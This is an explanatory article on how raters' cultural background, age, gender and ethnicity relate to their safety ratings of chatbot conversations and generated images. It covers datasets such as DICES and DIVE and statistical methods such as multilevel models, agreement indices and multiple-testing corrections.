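# Culture, demographics and human ratings of language model safety

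## How people rate the safety of model outputs, and what is recorded about them

A safety rating is one person's judgement of whether the output of a language model or image generator could do harm. Developers and research groups collect thousands of these judgements, often from paid workers, to measure how often a model misbehaves and to train it to misbehave less. The person judging is called a rater (or annotator), and the thing judged is called an item. An item may be a chatbot conversation, a generated image with its prompt, or a social media post. No model wrote the posts, but much of what researchers know about disagreement between raters comes from them, so it matters which kind of item a finding concerns.

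Raters disagree a lot about the safety of model outputs. Researchers have tried to work out how much of the disagreement is associated with age, gender or ethnicity, how much is associated with a rater's country or culture, and how much is individual variation.

### What a rater sees and answers

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, published 1,340 chatbot conversations with every rating people gave them, split into sets of 350 (DICES-350) and 990 (DICES-990). The people chatting had instructions to provoke the chatbot into an undesirable answer, and each conversation had at most five turns. Raters read the conversation and answered "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to questions about the chatbot's last reply, which covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. A single "Yes" made that rater's overall verdict unsafe. In DICES-350,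 just over 60% of the verdicts were safe and 33% were unsafe.

Many of the items are milder than the word "safety" suggests. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models predict human answers, reprints one from DICES-990. It is small talk about whether a person is all right, and it ends with the chatbot telling them they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters might disagree about whether that reply is considerate or cold, but they all have to decide whether it is unsafe for any reason.

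Other researchers use a scale. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people to rate DIVE, a set of 1,000 generated images with their prompts. Each person rated about 50 images, giving each two scores on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", one for how harmful they found the image themselves and one for how harmful they thought others would find it. They could also answer "Unsure", for instance when they did not understand a cultural reference. On average, they rated the images as more harmful to others than to themselves, so one person's response to an image can count as "safe" or "unsafe" depending on which answer the researcher keeps.

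### From ratings to a label

The usual way to turn several ratings into one label is a majority vote. Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, did this for a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models. Its 6,448 prompts come from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, and each pairs an innocent-looking question with an innocent-looking picture. For example, asking whether to pack an e-cigarette is unremarkable in most places, but bringing one into Singapore is illegal. Three local raters judge a model's reply "Safe", "Unsafe" or "Unsure", with written standards to consult in borderline cases, and the majority sets the label. The team then uses these labels to develop an automated evaluator, so the three raters' judgments also influence its ratings of replies that nobody has read.

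Developers also use majority labels to build safety classifiers, programs that screen what users type and what models answer. In *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), 12 raters supplied at least three ratings per item and agreed about 74% of the time. The majority rating decided whether a conversation counted as safe. The remaining large use of ratings is training the model itself on the answers people prefer. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* that the common methods of doing this also favour the majority or general preference and lose minority judgements.

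In a hypothetical example, a chatbot writes a joke about a drunken priest, and ten people vote on whether it is safe. Six of them live in country A and four in country B. Five of the ten are under 30.

| "Unsafe" votes | Under 30 | 30 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| Country B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Both | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 10 |

The ten raters judge the joke safe by six votes to four, but most projects pay for only three to five raters per item. If three of these ten were drawn at random, the majority would label the joke unsafe in 40 of the 120 possible draws, or one in three. Any three raters from country A would label it safe by majority, and any three from country B would label it unsafe.

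Using more raters reduces the effect of chance on the result, but it doesn't correct for the kinds of people recruited. DICES-350 has 104 usable ratings for every conversation, far more than is normal, yet the majority rating still differed from an in-house safety expert's label on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert rated the conversation unsafe and the majority rated it safe.

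### Where disagreement comes from

Researchers sort the causes in slightly different ways. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, name the rater, the item, and the guidelines and setting. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, give much the same list but separate what is particular to a rater from what the rater shares with a group. Together, the two lists give four sources: the item, the individual rater, the rater's group, and the instructions or setting.

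Some items would divide almost any pool of raters. Khurana and colleagues give the example of a post containing a reclaimed slur. Whether it is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the rater may not know. Their other example, "I hate boomers", is clear, but people disagree about whether boomers can be a target of hate speech. Researchers sometimes select such items deliberately. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images for DIVE on which six earlier judgements had split three to three, so the disagreement in DIVE does not show how often people differ over ordinary images.

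Individual raters differ in how strict they are. Xu and Jurgens cite research linking agreeableness and conscientiousness to more lenient ratings, and a study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters of DICES-350, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. Excluding them was sensible, but careless raters are hard to identify this way, because a rater who sincerely found nothing to object to would also give every conversation the same label.

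People who share a background may also interpret language in similar ways. In one study that Xu and Jurgens review, members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. Xu and Jurgens also warn that a difference between two groups' averages does not show how any particular member will rate, a caution that applies to everything that follows.

The rating task itself also affects ratings, which is easy to overlook. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, read 5,372 comments that DIVE's raters had left on the images. They found that the guidelines influenced which images people flagged and how they justified it, and that raters also counted distorted faces, or a mismatch between prompt and picture, towards harm. Instructions can also determine whose norms a rating expresses. The DIVE form has a question about the rater's own reaction, whereas Parrish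 and colleagues told raters to judge within the legal and social context of a named place. Their Korean results also show how hard it is to isolate the effect of the setting. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Either the language or the choice of raters could explain the difference, since a commercial supplier found the people for the English prompts while nine of the project's own co-authors rated the Korean ones.

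### Demographics and cultural background

In this literature, demographics are age, gender and ethnicity, plus education or socio-economic status where a study recorded them. Cultural background is the set of shared norms a rater grew up with or lives among. Researchers rarely measure those norms directly. Instead, they record a rater's country of birth, country of residence or nationality as a proxy, which is debatable. Demographics are also proxies; Aroyo and colleagues use them to represent social experiences that are difficult to measure.

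Culture and demographics overlap, mostly because ethnicity counts as a demographic but often tracks where a person or their family comes from. DIVE's ethnic categories include South Asian and East Asian, and its raters all lived in Britain or the United States but were born in about 50 countries. A woman born in Lahore who moved to Leeds at 25 and a woman born in Leeds to parents from Lahore can both tick "South Asian". If they rate alike, the reason may be their shared ethnicity or norms that the second woman's family brought from Lahore. The problem is clearest in DICES-990, which draws on raters in India and the United States. In the part that later researchers analysed, all the Indian raters fell into a single ethnic category.

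The main question is whether knowing a rater's cultural background still improves the prediction of their rating once age, gender and ethnicity are known. If it doesn't, a developer can recruit a balanced pool of raters within one country and lose little. Otherwise, that pool will miss cultural differences in ratings, however well it is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

Raw comparisons can't answer this because they mix the effects of country and age, as the ten ratings of the priest joke show. Three of the four raters in country B objected, compared with one of six in country A, but country B's raters are mostly young, and nobody over 30 objected in either country. After accounting for age, the only evidence in the table of a difference between countries is one young rater from country A who said "safe".

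### How seldom the question can be asked

To separate the two influences, researchers need both kinds of information about the same raters, which they rarely have. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) followed the citations of prominent safety datasets and searched the major conferences in language technology, machine learning, computer vision and fairness for the words "culture", "dataset" and "safety". They found 1,062 candidate records, and eight datasets qualified: DIVE, DICES-990, PRISM, CulturalFrames, NLPositionality, D3CODE, CREHate and a study of the severity of harmful topics. The counts below include only the raters left after Saakyan and colleagues cleaned the data, so DICES-990 has 119 raters here but 173 in its original release.

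| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Demographics besides age and gender | Country information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Generated images with prompts | 636 | Ethnicity | Birth, nationality, residence |
| CulturalFrames | Generated images, for stereotypes | 379 | Education, employment | Birth, nationality, residence |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,303 | Ethnicity, education, employment, marital status | Birth, residence |
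| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | Ethnicity, education | Residence (2 countries) |
| NLPositionality | Text, for hate speech | 505 | Ethnicity | Residence, longest residence |
| D3CODE | Online comments, for offensiveness | 4,309 | Socio-economic status | Residence (21 countries) |
| CREHate | Online posts, for hate speech | 1,039 | Ethnicity, education, sexual orientation | Nationality (5 countries) |
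| Severity | Harmful topics, for how upsetting they are | 1,416 | Ethnicity, education | Residence (8 countries) |

Even these eight datasets provide limited evidence. Only two concern chatbot conversations, and in one of them, PRISM, each person rated their own conversation, so no item has ratings from more than one person. CulturalFrames and D3CODE have no data on raters' ethnicity, so researchers can test the exact question on at most six datasets. In NLPositionality, 97% of the raters came from countries with broadly similar values. None of the eight teams set recruitment quotas for all four of cultural background, age, gender and ethnicity.

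Researchers across the field usually describe how they recruited raters but often omit other details about them. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. Authors described recruitment in 90.4% of tasks, but raters' command of the language in only 24.0% and their training in 18.7%, and they often left out socio-demographic details. Studies that evaluate models reported less than studies that build datasets. The true rates are probably lower, because the search favoured papers that emphasise their human raters.

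Safety papers also report incomplete information about their raters. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes the 20 to 30 people behind a new benchmark for safety classifiers as coming from "geographically diverse regions" and says that over 80% had a degree. Parrish and colleagues, who set out to study culture, recorded religion for their Indian raters but not for those in Singapore. For Singapore and part of Korea, they relied on a voluntary survey that 34 of 107 contributors answered.

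Researchers have drawn three conclusions from this evidence. Rastogi and colleagues argue that age, gender and ethnicity, especially in combination, are crucial to understanding how people see harm in generated images. Saakyan and colleagues argue that cultural background captures something those categories miss, because including it improved prediction in six of their eight datasets. Others think individuals differ more than groups do. Maurer and colleagues found some support for this in two collections of social media comments, where no single rater characteristic still predicted the ratings once the analysis allowed each rater a personal baseline.

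## Statistical methods for separating culture from demographics

Researchers reach different conclusions about culture and demographics partly because they compare raters in different ways. The simplest way is to average each group's ratings, but as the votes on the priest joke showed, this can confuse the effect of country with the effect of age. It can even produce a gap between countries when country has no effect. Suppose 100 people in India and 100 in the United States rate the same chatbot reply. In both countries, 40% of raters under 30 call the reply unsafe, as do 20% of older raters. If most of the Indian raters are under 30 and most of the American raters are older, a larger share of the Indian raters will call the reply unsafe.

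| "Unsafe" votes | Under 30 | 30 or over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |
| United States | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

The 12-percentage-point gap between the country averages is due entirely to age. Averages can also hide a real difference. If the American raters had been 12 points stricter than the Indian raters at every age, both countries would have averaged 36%.

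One way to separate culture from age is to compare young Indians with young Americans and older Indians with older Americans. Rastogi and colleagues used a similar method to compare women's and men's ratings of the generated images in DIVE. They split the ratings by the rater's age group and ethnicity and the image's topic, compared the sexes within each combination, and averaged the results, giving more weight to combinations with more ratings. Three age groups, five ethnicities and 19 topics make up to 285 comparisons. DIVE can support that many because the team recruited similar numbers of people in every demographic subgroup. Splitting the same ratings again by eight cultural regions would leave an average of about 14 ratings per combination, and many combinations would probably have none.

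### Agreement within and between groups

Another approach is to measure who agrees with whom. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, set out the version that Rastogi and colleagues later applied to DIVE. It starts with inter-rater reliability, the agreement among members of one group, usually in the form of Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

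The chance figure is the disagreement expected if every rater kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. If pairs of raters disagree 30% of the time and would disagree 40% of the time by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.40 = 0.25. This correction matters for safety data because "safe" is often by far the most common answer, so two raters can agree most of the time even if neither reads the items.

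Cross-group reliability uses the same idea, but each pair consists of one rater from the group and one from outside it. Dividing one figure by the other gives the group association index:

group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. This can happen whether everybody agrees or nobody does, so neither agreement within the group nor agreement with outsiders is informative alone. Among DIVE's Black raters aged 18 to 27, agreement within the group was 0.326 and agreement with everyone else was 0.235, so the index was 1.38. Latinx raters aged 44 or over had an index of 0.83, so they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret values below 1 as a sign that something other than the chosen category may be dividing the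 raters.

To check whether an index could be due to chance, a permutation test shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters while leaving each person's ratings unchanged. It recalculates the index after every shuffle and counts how often the result is more extreme than the real value. The test avoids the usual assumption that observations are independent, which is false here because each person rates many items and each item has many raters.

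The index is good at finding cohesive groups, but it doesn't show whether a group is stricter or more lenient than others. A group can also have a high index and still disagree a lot internally, as young Black raters did, with an alpha of 0.326. The index's main limitation for studying culture is that it doesn't control for other variables. If the Indian raters in the table above had a high index, their youth could still be the reason.

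A researcher could address this by calculating the index for narrower groups, such as Indian women under 30, but each group would need several members who rated the same items. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people in each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Each person saw only about a twentieth of the images, so an image received roughly one rating from each combination and seldom had two raters from the same combination to compare. The published index values are for single characteristics and pairs. Dividing the 30 combinations among eight cultural regions would make 240 groups with fewer than three people in each, even if the raters were spread evenly. Saakyan and colleagues therefore chose a multilevel model, which doesn't need many raters in every combination.

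### Building the multilevel model

A multilevel model is a regression that gives each rater and each item its own baseline. In words, the simplest version is:

rating = overall mean + rater effect + item effect + error

Saakyan and colleagues write it as:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Hᵢⱼ is the harm rating that rater i gives item j, and β₀ is the overall mean. The rater effect uᵢ is how much stricter or more lenient the rater is than average, and the item effect vⱼ is how much more or less harmful the item seems than average. The error εᵢⱼ is the remainder. On a scale from 0 to 4, a rating of 3 might consist of an overall mean of 1.0, plus 0.4 for a strict rater, 1.1 for a harmful image and 0.5 of error.

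The rater and item effects are "random effects", which means the model assumes that each set follows a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width. The squared width for raters is the rater variance, the part of the variation that comes from some people being consistently stricter than others. In the Severity ratings of 66 harmful topics, the variances are 0.49 for raters, 0.17 for topics and 0.77 for error, so consistent differences between people account for about a third of the total. These proportions depend heavily on the items. For the texts rated for hate speech in NLPositionality, the item variance is about seven times the rater variance.

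The next step adds demographics:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + a·Aᵢ + g·Gᵢ + e·Eᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Aᵢ, Gᵢ and Eᵢ record rater i's age group, gender and ethnicity as strings of ones and zeros, and a, g and e are the coefficients the model estimates for them. Each coefficient is a "fixed effect", an average difference from a reference group across the population. In one of the DIVE models the reference is an East Asian millennial man, and the coefficient for women is 0.25, so women on average rate an image a quarter of a point more harmful than men of the same age group and ethnicity. The term uᵢ now measures how strict a person is compared with others who share their age group, gender and ethnicity.

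Culture enters in the same way:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + a·Aᵢ + g·Gᵢ + e·Eᵢ + c·Cᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Cᵢ records the rater's cultural zone, and c contains the coefficients for the zones. A cultural zone is a group of countries whose populations give similar answers to surveys about values. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel mapped these zones using the World Values Survey. Eight zones require seven terms because one zone serves as the reference. If a model of this kind were fitted to the invented ratings from India and the United States, age would account for the gap and the estimated country effect would be zero.

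Up to this point, the model assumes that age works in the same way everywhere. Interactions relax that assumption:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + a·Aᵢ + g·Gᵢ + e·Eᵢ + c·Cᵢ + p·(Cᵢ×Aᵢ) + q·(Cᵢ×Gᵢ) + r·(Cᵢ×Eᵢ) + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

The products in brackets identify raters who belong to both a particular zone and a particular age group, gender or ethnicity, and p, q and r are the products' coefficients. If older raters were 0.2 points more lenient than younger ones in one zone but 0.1 points stricter in another, the interaction between age and zone would be 0.3. Interactions require a lot of data. For PRISM's chatbot conversations, seven zone terms and 11 demographic terms make 77 possible products, but the fitted model has only 46, mostly because some combinations had no raters.

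For yes-or-no ratings, the same sum predicts the log-odds of an "unsafe" answer, and the separate error term drops out.

A regression cannot separate the effects of two characteristics that always occur together. In *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024) fitted multilevel models to 101,286 ratings of the DICES chatbot conversations. In their final models, they added "South Asian" to the variable for race and ethnicity instead of including a separate variable for whether a rater lived in India or the United States. They say the race and ethnicity variable is best understood as a mixture of race, ethnicity and nationality.

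A zone or ethnicity coefficient is also an average over all items, so differences that run in opposite directions can cancel out. Homan and colleagues quote a conversation that begins with a user proposing to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replying cheerfully. Among American raters, 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters called the reply unsafe. If White raters were stricter about some other conversations, the average difference could be close to zero even though the two groups disagreed sharply about particular replies. Homan and colleagues describe an extension that lets the effect of ethnicity vary between conversations, but it requires estimating many more quantities.

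### Why every rater needs a baseline

Many earlier analyses left out the rater effect, uᵢ, which makes group differences look far more certain than they are. If one woman is unusually strict and rates 50 comments, a model without rater effects counts her ratings as 50 independent pieces of evidence that women are strict, even though they all come from one person whose strictness may have nothing to do with her gender.

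Maurer and colleagues measured the consequences by repeating the original analysis of POPQUORN, a collection of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness. They fitted the same regression with item effects only and then with both item and rater effects:

| Rater group | Estimate, items only | Standard error | Estimate, items and raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25–29 | −0.300 | 0.045 | −0.297 | 0.159 |
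| Black or African American | 0.183 | 0.045 | 0.187 | 0.160 |
| Women | −0.021 | 0.020 | −0.015 | 0.072 |

Adding rater effects hardly changed the estimates, but it made the standard errors, which measure their uncertainty, about three and a half times as large. Of the 16 demographic terms, 14 were statistically significant without rater effects and none were with them. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent observations, so for comparing groups, the 13,036 ratings gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

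The groups in POPQUORN may still differ. The estimate for people aged 25 to 29 is about 0.3 points below the reference age group, but the dataset's 262 raters are too few to tell whether that difference would appear again with new people. More ratings from the same raters would not help much.

### Testing whether culture improves the model

A model that includes both demographics and culture will always fit the existing data at least as well as one with demographics alone, because it has more terms to adjust. Saakyan and colleagues use three measures to decide whether the improvement is meaningful.

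The likelihood ratio test compares how probable the observed ratings are under each model. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood, and the test statistic, chi-square, is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the added terms were useless, chi-square would on average equal the number of terms added. The p-value is the probability of a chi-square at least as large as the observed one if the added terms were useless.

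The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, adds a charge for complexity. It equals twice the number of estimated quantities minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower values are better. Comparing two models therefore takes one line of arithmetic:

AIC change = 2 × (number of added terms) − chi-square

For example, Saakyan and colleagues fitted a model with nine estimated parameters and no demographics to the PRISM data, then added seven terms for the cultural zone of the rater's country of birth. The log-likelihood rose from −29,743.9 to −29,733.3, which gives a chi-square of 21.26 when calculated from the unrounded values. Seven terms with no real effect would give a chi-square of about 7 on average, and the p-value is 0.003. The AIC changes by 2 × 7 − 21.26 = −7.26, so the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for adding seven terms.

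They also tried zones combining birthplace and residence, such as being born in Catholic Europe and living in an English-speaking country. This raised chi-square to 32.40 but required 22 added terms. The AIC was therefore 2 × 22 − 32.40 = 11.60 higher than that of the model without culture, which indicates a worse model.

The percentage reduction in rater variance comes closer to measuring the size of the effect. It shows how much of the consistent difference between raters their group accounts for. In PRISM, adding cultural zones to the model reduced rater variance from 139.69 to 137.70, or by 1.42%. The square roots of these variances give the typical spread between raters, which was 11.8 points on PRISM's scale of about 100 points before the zones were added and 11.7 afterwards. A highly statistically significant difference between groups can therefore be of little use for predicting a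 particular person's rating.

Statistical significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. In CulturalFrames' ratings of generated images, adding demographics cut rater variance by 4.43%, but with 379 raters the improvement was not significant (p = 0.134). In D3CODE, where 4,309 people rated online comments, adding demographics cut the variance by only 0.80%, but the improvement was significant (p < 0.001).

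The variance figure also has a weakness, because it does not penalize added terms. Demographics reduced rater variance in NLPositionality by 10.52%, the largest demographic reduction in any of the eight datasets, yet the AIC, which does penalize added terms, rose by 5.50. The model had separate terms for some ethnic categories with hardly any members, and a term for one or two people can absorb their personal strictness without measuring anything about their group.

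The order in which variables enter a model also matters. When ethnicity and cultural zone overlap, the explanatory power they share is attributed to whichever enters first. The PRISM example adds culture to a model without demographics, so some of the improvement may be due to ethnicity. To test whether culture adds anything beyond demographics, a researcher has to enter demographics first. Saakyan and colleagues did this with PRISM, and culture still improved the fit.

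Other teams use different methods for the same purpose. Homan and colleagues compared models by estimating how well they would predict ratings left out of the fitting. Maurer and colleagues used Bayesian models that shrink weak effects towards zero.

### Correcting for many tests

If culture had no effect in any of eight datasets, testing each one at the 0.05 level would still have a 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, chance of producing at least one false positive. The risk is higher for agreement measures, because a study may calculate an index for dozens of groups.

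Saakyan et al., Rastogi et al. and Prabhakaran et al. all use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the findings declared significant. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold, 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones.

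When Saakyan and colleagues tested whether the effects of demographics differ between cultural zones, the p-value for DIVE was 0.045. That would be significant in a single test, but as the second smallest of eight p-values, it had to be no greater than 0.05 × 2/8 = 0.0125, so the result was not significant.

How strictly to correct for multiple comparisons is partly a matter of taste. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that some statisticians would avoid p-values altogether in exploratory work, while others worry that corrections cause researchers to miss real discoveries. They report results with and without the correction, so readers can apply their own standard. Results that are significant only without the correction are best treated as hypotheses to test in another study.

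### Who rated which items

Even a well-specified model depends on how the researchers assigned items to raters. In a crossed design, raters from every group judge the same items. D3CODE, CREHate, DICES-990 and Severity use this design across countries. If Indian and American raters score the same conversation differently, differences in content can't explain the gap.

In a nested design, each group rates its own items. In CulturalFrames, for example, raters from each culture judged a separate set of images. Suppose that Indian raters found their images more stereotypical than Brazilian raters found theirs. The Indian raters might be stricter, or the image generator might produce worse stereotypes of India. An item effect can't separate these explanations, because no image has ratings from both countries. To attribute the difference to the raters, a researcher has to make the strong assumption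 that the two sets of images were equally stereotypical.

The PRISM model has no item effect, because people rated only their own conversations. It can still estimate rater effects, because each person rated five or six conversations on average. It also adjusts for the type of conversation and the chatbot involved. But people from different places may raise different subjects and get different replies, so the 1.42% reduction in rater variance could come partly from what people talked about.

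Most large datasets are partially crossed, meaning that each person rates only some of the items. This matters little if items are assigned at random and the groups are large. With small groups, a chance imbalance in who rates which items can look like a cultural difference. Maurer and colleagues found an example in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of social media comments, where Hindu raters appeared to respond differently to comments full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. More Hindu raters had happened to receive such comments, and they tended to rate them as not hateful. Maurer and colleagues concluded that the pattern was an artefact of how the data and raters had been sampled.

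### Testing whether values carry the effect of region

A region coefficient shows that people from different places rate differently after adjustment for demographics, but not why. If they rate differently because they hold different values, measures of those values should account for at least some of the difference. Mediation analysis can test this.

Suppose raters in region A score social media posts 0.50 points more offensive than raters in region B. The researcher also gives everyone a questionnaire on how much they care about protecting vulnerable people. The analysis then has two links to estimate:

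- **From region to value:** raters in region A score 0.80 points higher on care.
- **From value to rating:** among raters in the same region, each extra point of care goes with a rating 0.40 points higher.

Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 points, so care accounts for 64% of the regional difference in this example. The other 0.18 points are the direct effect, which care doesn't account for. If either link were zero, the indirect effect would be zero. The estimate also needs a margin of error, which researchers often get by repeatedly resampling the raters and recalculating the product.

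Maurer and colleagues come close to testing one part of this, the link from values to ratings, with D3CODE, whose raters completed a questionnaire on moral values. They split the raters at random into two halves and fitted a model to each, with country among the predictors. In both halves, people who scored higher on care gave different ratings from people who scored lower, which supports the link. To show that country affects ratings through care, they would also have to estimate how care differs between countries and how much of the country effect it accounts for.

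The method requires a measurement of each rater's own values. Scores from the Inglehart-Welzel map are unsuitable because everyone from the same country gets the same score, so the effect of values can't be separated from other effects of country. Even with individual scores, the calculation relies on causal assumptions that the data can't confirm. For example, people who are easily upset might both score high on care and rate posts harshly. Part of the apparent effect of care would then be an effect of temperament, and recruiting more raters wouldn't correct the error.

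## The view that age, gender and ethnicity capture the differences that matter

A developer can recruit a varied pool of raters fairly cheaply by setting quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Platforms that supply paid participants already have this information, so a researcher can ask for 25 Black women under 28 without designing a questionnaire. Rastogi and colleagues recruited DIVE's 637 raters this way through Prolific and paid each $22.50, or about $14,300 in total. Measuring every rater's values would take longer, and researchers couldn't set quotas for those values until they had collected the answers.

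Supporters of this view attribute differences in judgement to experience rather than to a birth year or ethnic category itself. Aroyo and colleagues argue that people with similar backgrounds tend to have similar social experiences, which shape their opinions in similar ways. For example, Black raters called the chatbot's cheerful reply about the "lynching tree" unsafe about twice as often as White raters did. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a longer early version of their 2024 analysis, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence made Black Americans more sensitive to it. Experience can also give raters knowledge that others lack, such as how to recognise what Homan and colleagues call "dog whistles", racist messages in innocent-looking words. If nobody in the pool recognises the phrase, adding more people with the same background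 probably won't help.

Saakyan and colleagues found that demographics also helped predict ratings, improving the fit in six of eight datasets even with a personal baseline for every rater. The strongest version of the view concerns combinations of characteristics. In 1989 the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for the way overlapping identities can expose people to discrimination that no single identity explains. In safety ratings, the difference between women and men might depend on their ethnicity. If women were stricter than men in one ethnic group and more lenient in another, a comparison of all women with all men could show almost no difference.

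### Chatbot conversations

Aroyo and colleagues designed the two parts of DICES for different comparisons. DICES-350 was for comparing demographic groups within one country. The team aimed to recruit 120 people in the United States, divided equally among the 12 combinations of three age groups and four ethnic groups. Every rater judged all 350 conversations. For DICES-990, the team recruited 93 people in India and 80 in the United States. Each rater judged only some of the conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

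The DICES-350 groups ended up less equal than planned. After Aroyo and colleagues removed unreliable raters, 104 people remained:

| Characteristic | Raters |
|---|---|
| Gender | 57 women, 47 men |
| Age group | 49 Gen Z, 28 millennial, 27 Gen X or older |
| Ethnicity | 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latinx, 21 Asian, 13 multiracial |

Raters first said whether the conversation was in English, comprehensible and on a familiar topic. They then answered 16 safety questions: eight about harmful content, four about unfair bias, two about policy breaches, and one each about misinformation and political affiliation. DICES-990 had 24 safety questions. Because a single "Yes" makes the overall verdict unsafe, a rater who objects only to a political opinion counts the same as one who sees incitement to violence. Two groups can therefore have the same share of unsafe verdicts for different reasons.

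The choice of conversations probably made ethnicity and gender matter more than they would in ordinary use. Experts classified about 22% of the conversations as about race, 14% as about politics and 10% as about gender. Raters might differ much less by ethnicity when judging requests for recipes.

Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement within ethnic groups. Latinx raters agreed most by inter-rater reliability, which corrects for chance agreement, but White raters agreed most by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

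### Single characteristics and combinations

Homan and colleagues fitted their multilevel models to the verdicts of 252 raters across both parts of DICES. They coded "safe" as 0, "unsure" as 1 and "unsafe" as 2. One model estimated separate effects for ethnicity, gender, age and education. Another let the effects of gender and age differ between ethnic groups. The models were Bayesian, so each estimate has a 95% interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

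Only age had a clear effect of its own. Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Among White raters, the reference group, the coefficient for increasing age was −0.43, with an interval from −0.60 to −0.26. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the coefficient, graph and discussion all show that younger raters were stricter. The effect seemed less than half as large among Black and East Asian raters, although the intervals for those differences included zero.

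Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone. The combination of the two was more informative. Adding the model's coefficients gives the approximate gap between women and men in each ethnic group, where a positive number means that women were stricter:

| Ethnic group | Women minus men | Difference from the gap among White raters (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 0.70 | 0.50 (−0.07 to 1.08) |
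| White | 0.20 | Reference |
| Latinx | 0.10 | −0.10 (−0.72 to 0.54) |
| Black | −0.04 | −0.24 (−0.95 to 0.45) |
| East Asian | −0.58 | −0.78 (−1.46 to −0.13) |

The numbers are on the model's underlying scale of perceived harm, where one unit is the standard deviation of the unexplained variation. South Asian women were stricter than South Asian men, while East Asian women were more lenient than East Asian men. A comparison of all women with all men would hide this kind of pattern. However, only the East Asian interval excludes zero, and the study had just 24 East Asian raters in total.

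The South Asian result is harder to interpret because about 95% of the people in that category lived in India, so the result could reflect nationality as much as ethnicity. Homan and colleagues add that South Asian women may have lacked the cultural context for some of the conversations on which they disagreed most with other raters, an explanation that concerns culture at least as much as demographics.

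Some of the combinations include very few people. The largest interaction in the model, 1.18, indicates that South Asian raters were much stricter than White raters about the DICES-350 conversations, relative to their ratings in the first round of DICES-990. All DICES-350 raters were in the United States, where the whole study had five South Asian raters.

For most groups, education made little difference. Raters with no more than a high school education had a coefficient of 0.14 compared with those who had been to college, with an interval of −0.17 to 0.44. The exception was Indigenous raters, a category that included American Indians, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Homan and colleagues estimate that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call a conversation unsafe, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, and only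 ten Indigenous people took part. That is too few to base a recruitment policy on, but the result is a reason to recruit more Indigenous raters.

Indigenous raters also responded more strongly to the severity of a conversation. In the 2023 version, Homan and colleagues estimate that an Indigenous woman's chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% when experts considered it benign to 53% when they considered it extreme. Among White women, the difference was 11 percentage points. The estimate for Indigenous women is also based on the same ten people.

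Overall trends can also reverse on particular items. Younger raters were stricter on average, but 67% of raters in Gen X or older called the lynching-tree reply unsafe, compared with 55% of Gen Z.

Combinations of demographic traits did little to improve prediction. A model with only baselines for raters and conversations accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding ethnicity, gender, age and education as separate effects raised this to 60.4%, and letting the effects differ between ethnic groups left it unchanged. Demographics therefore mostly helped to explain differences that the simplest model had already attributed to individual raters. In *PluriHarms* (2026), where people rated the harmfulness of prompts, coefficients for combinations of rater traits and types of harm were also small, at most 0.036.

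### Generated images

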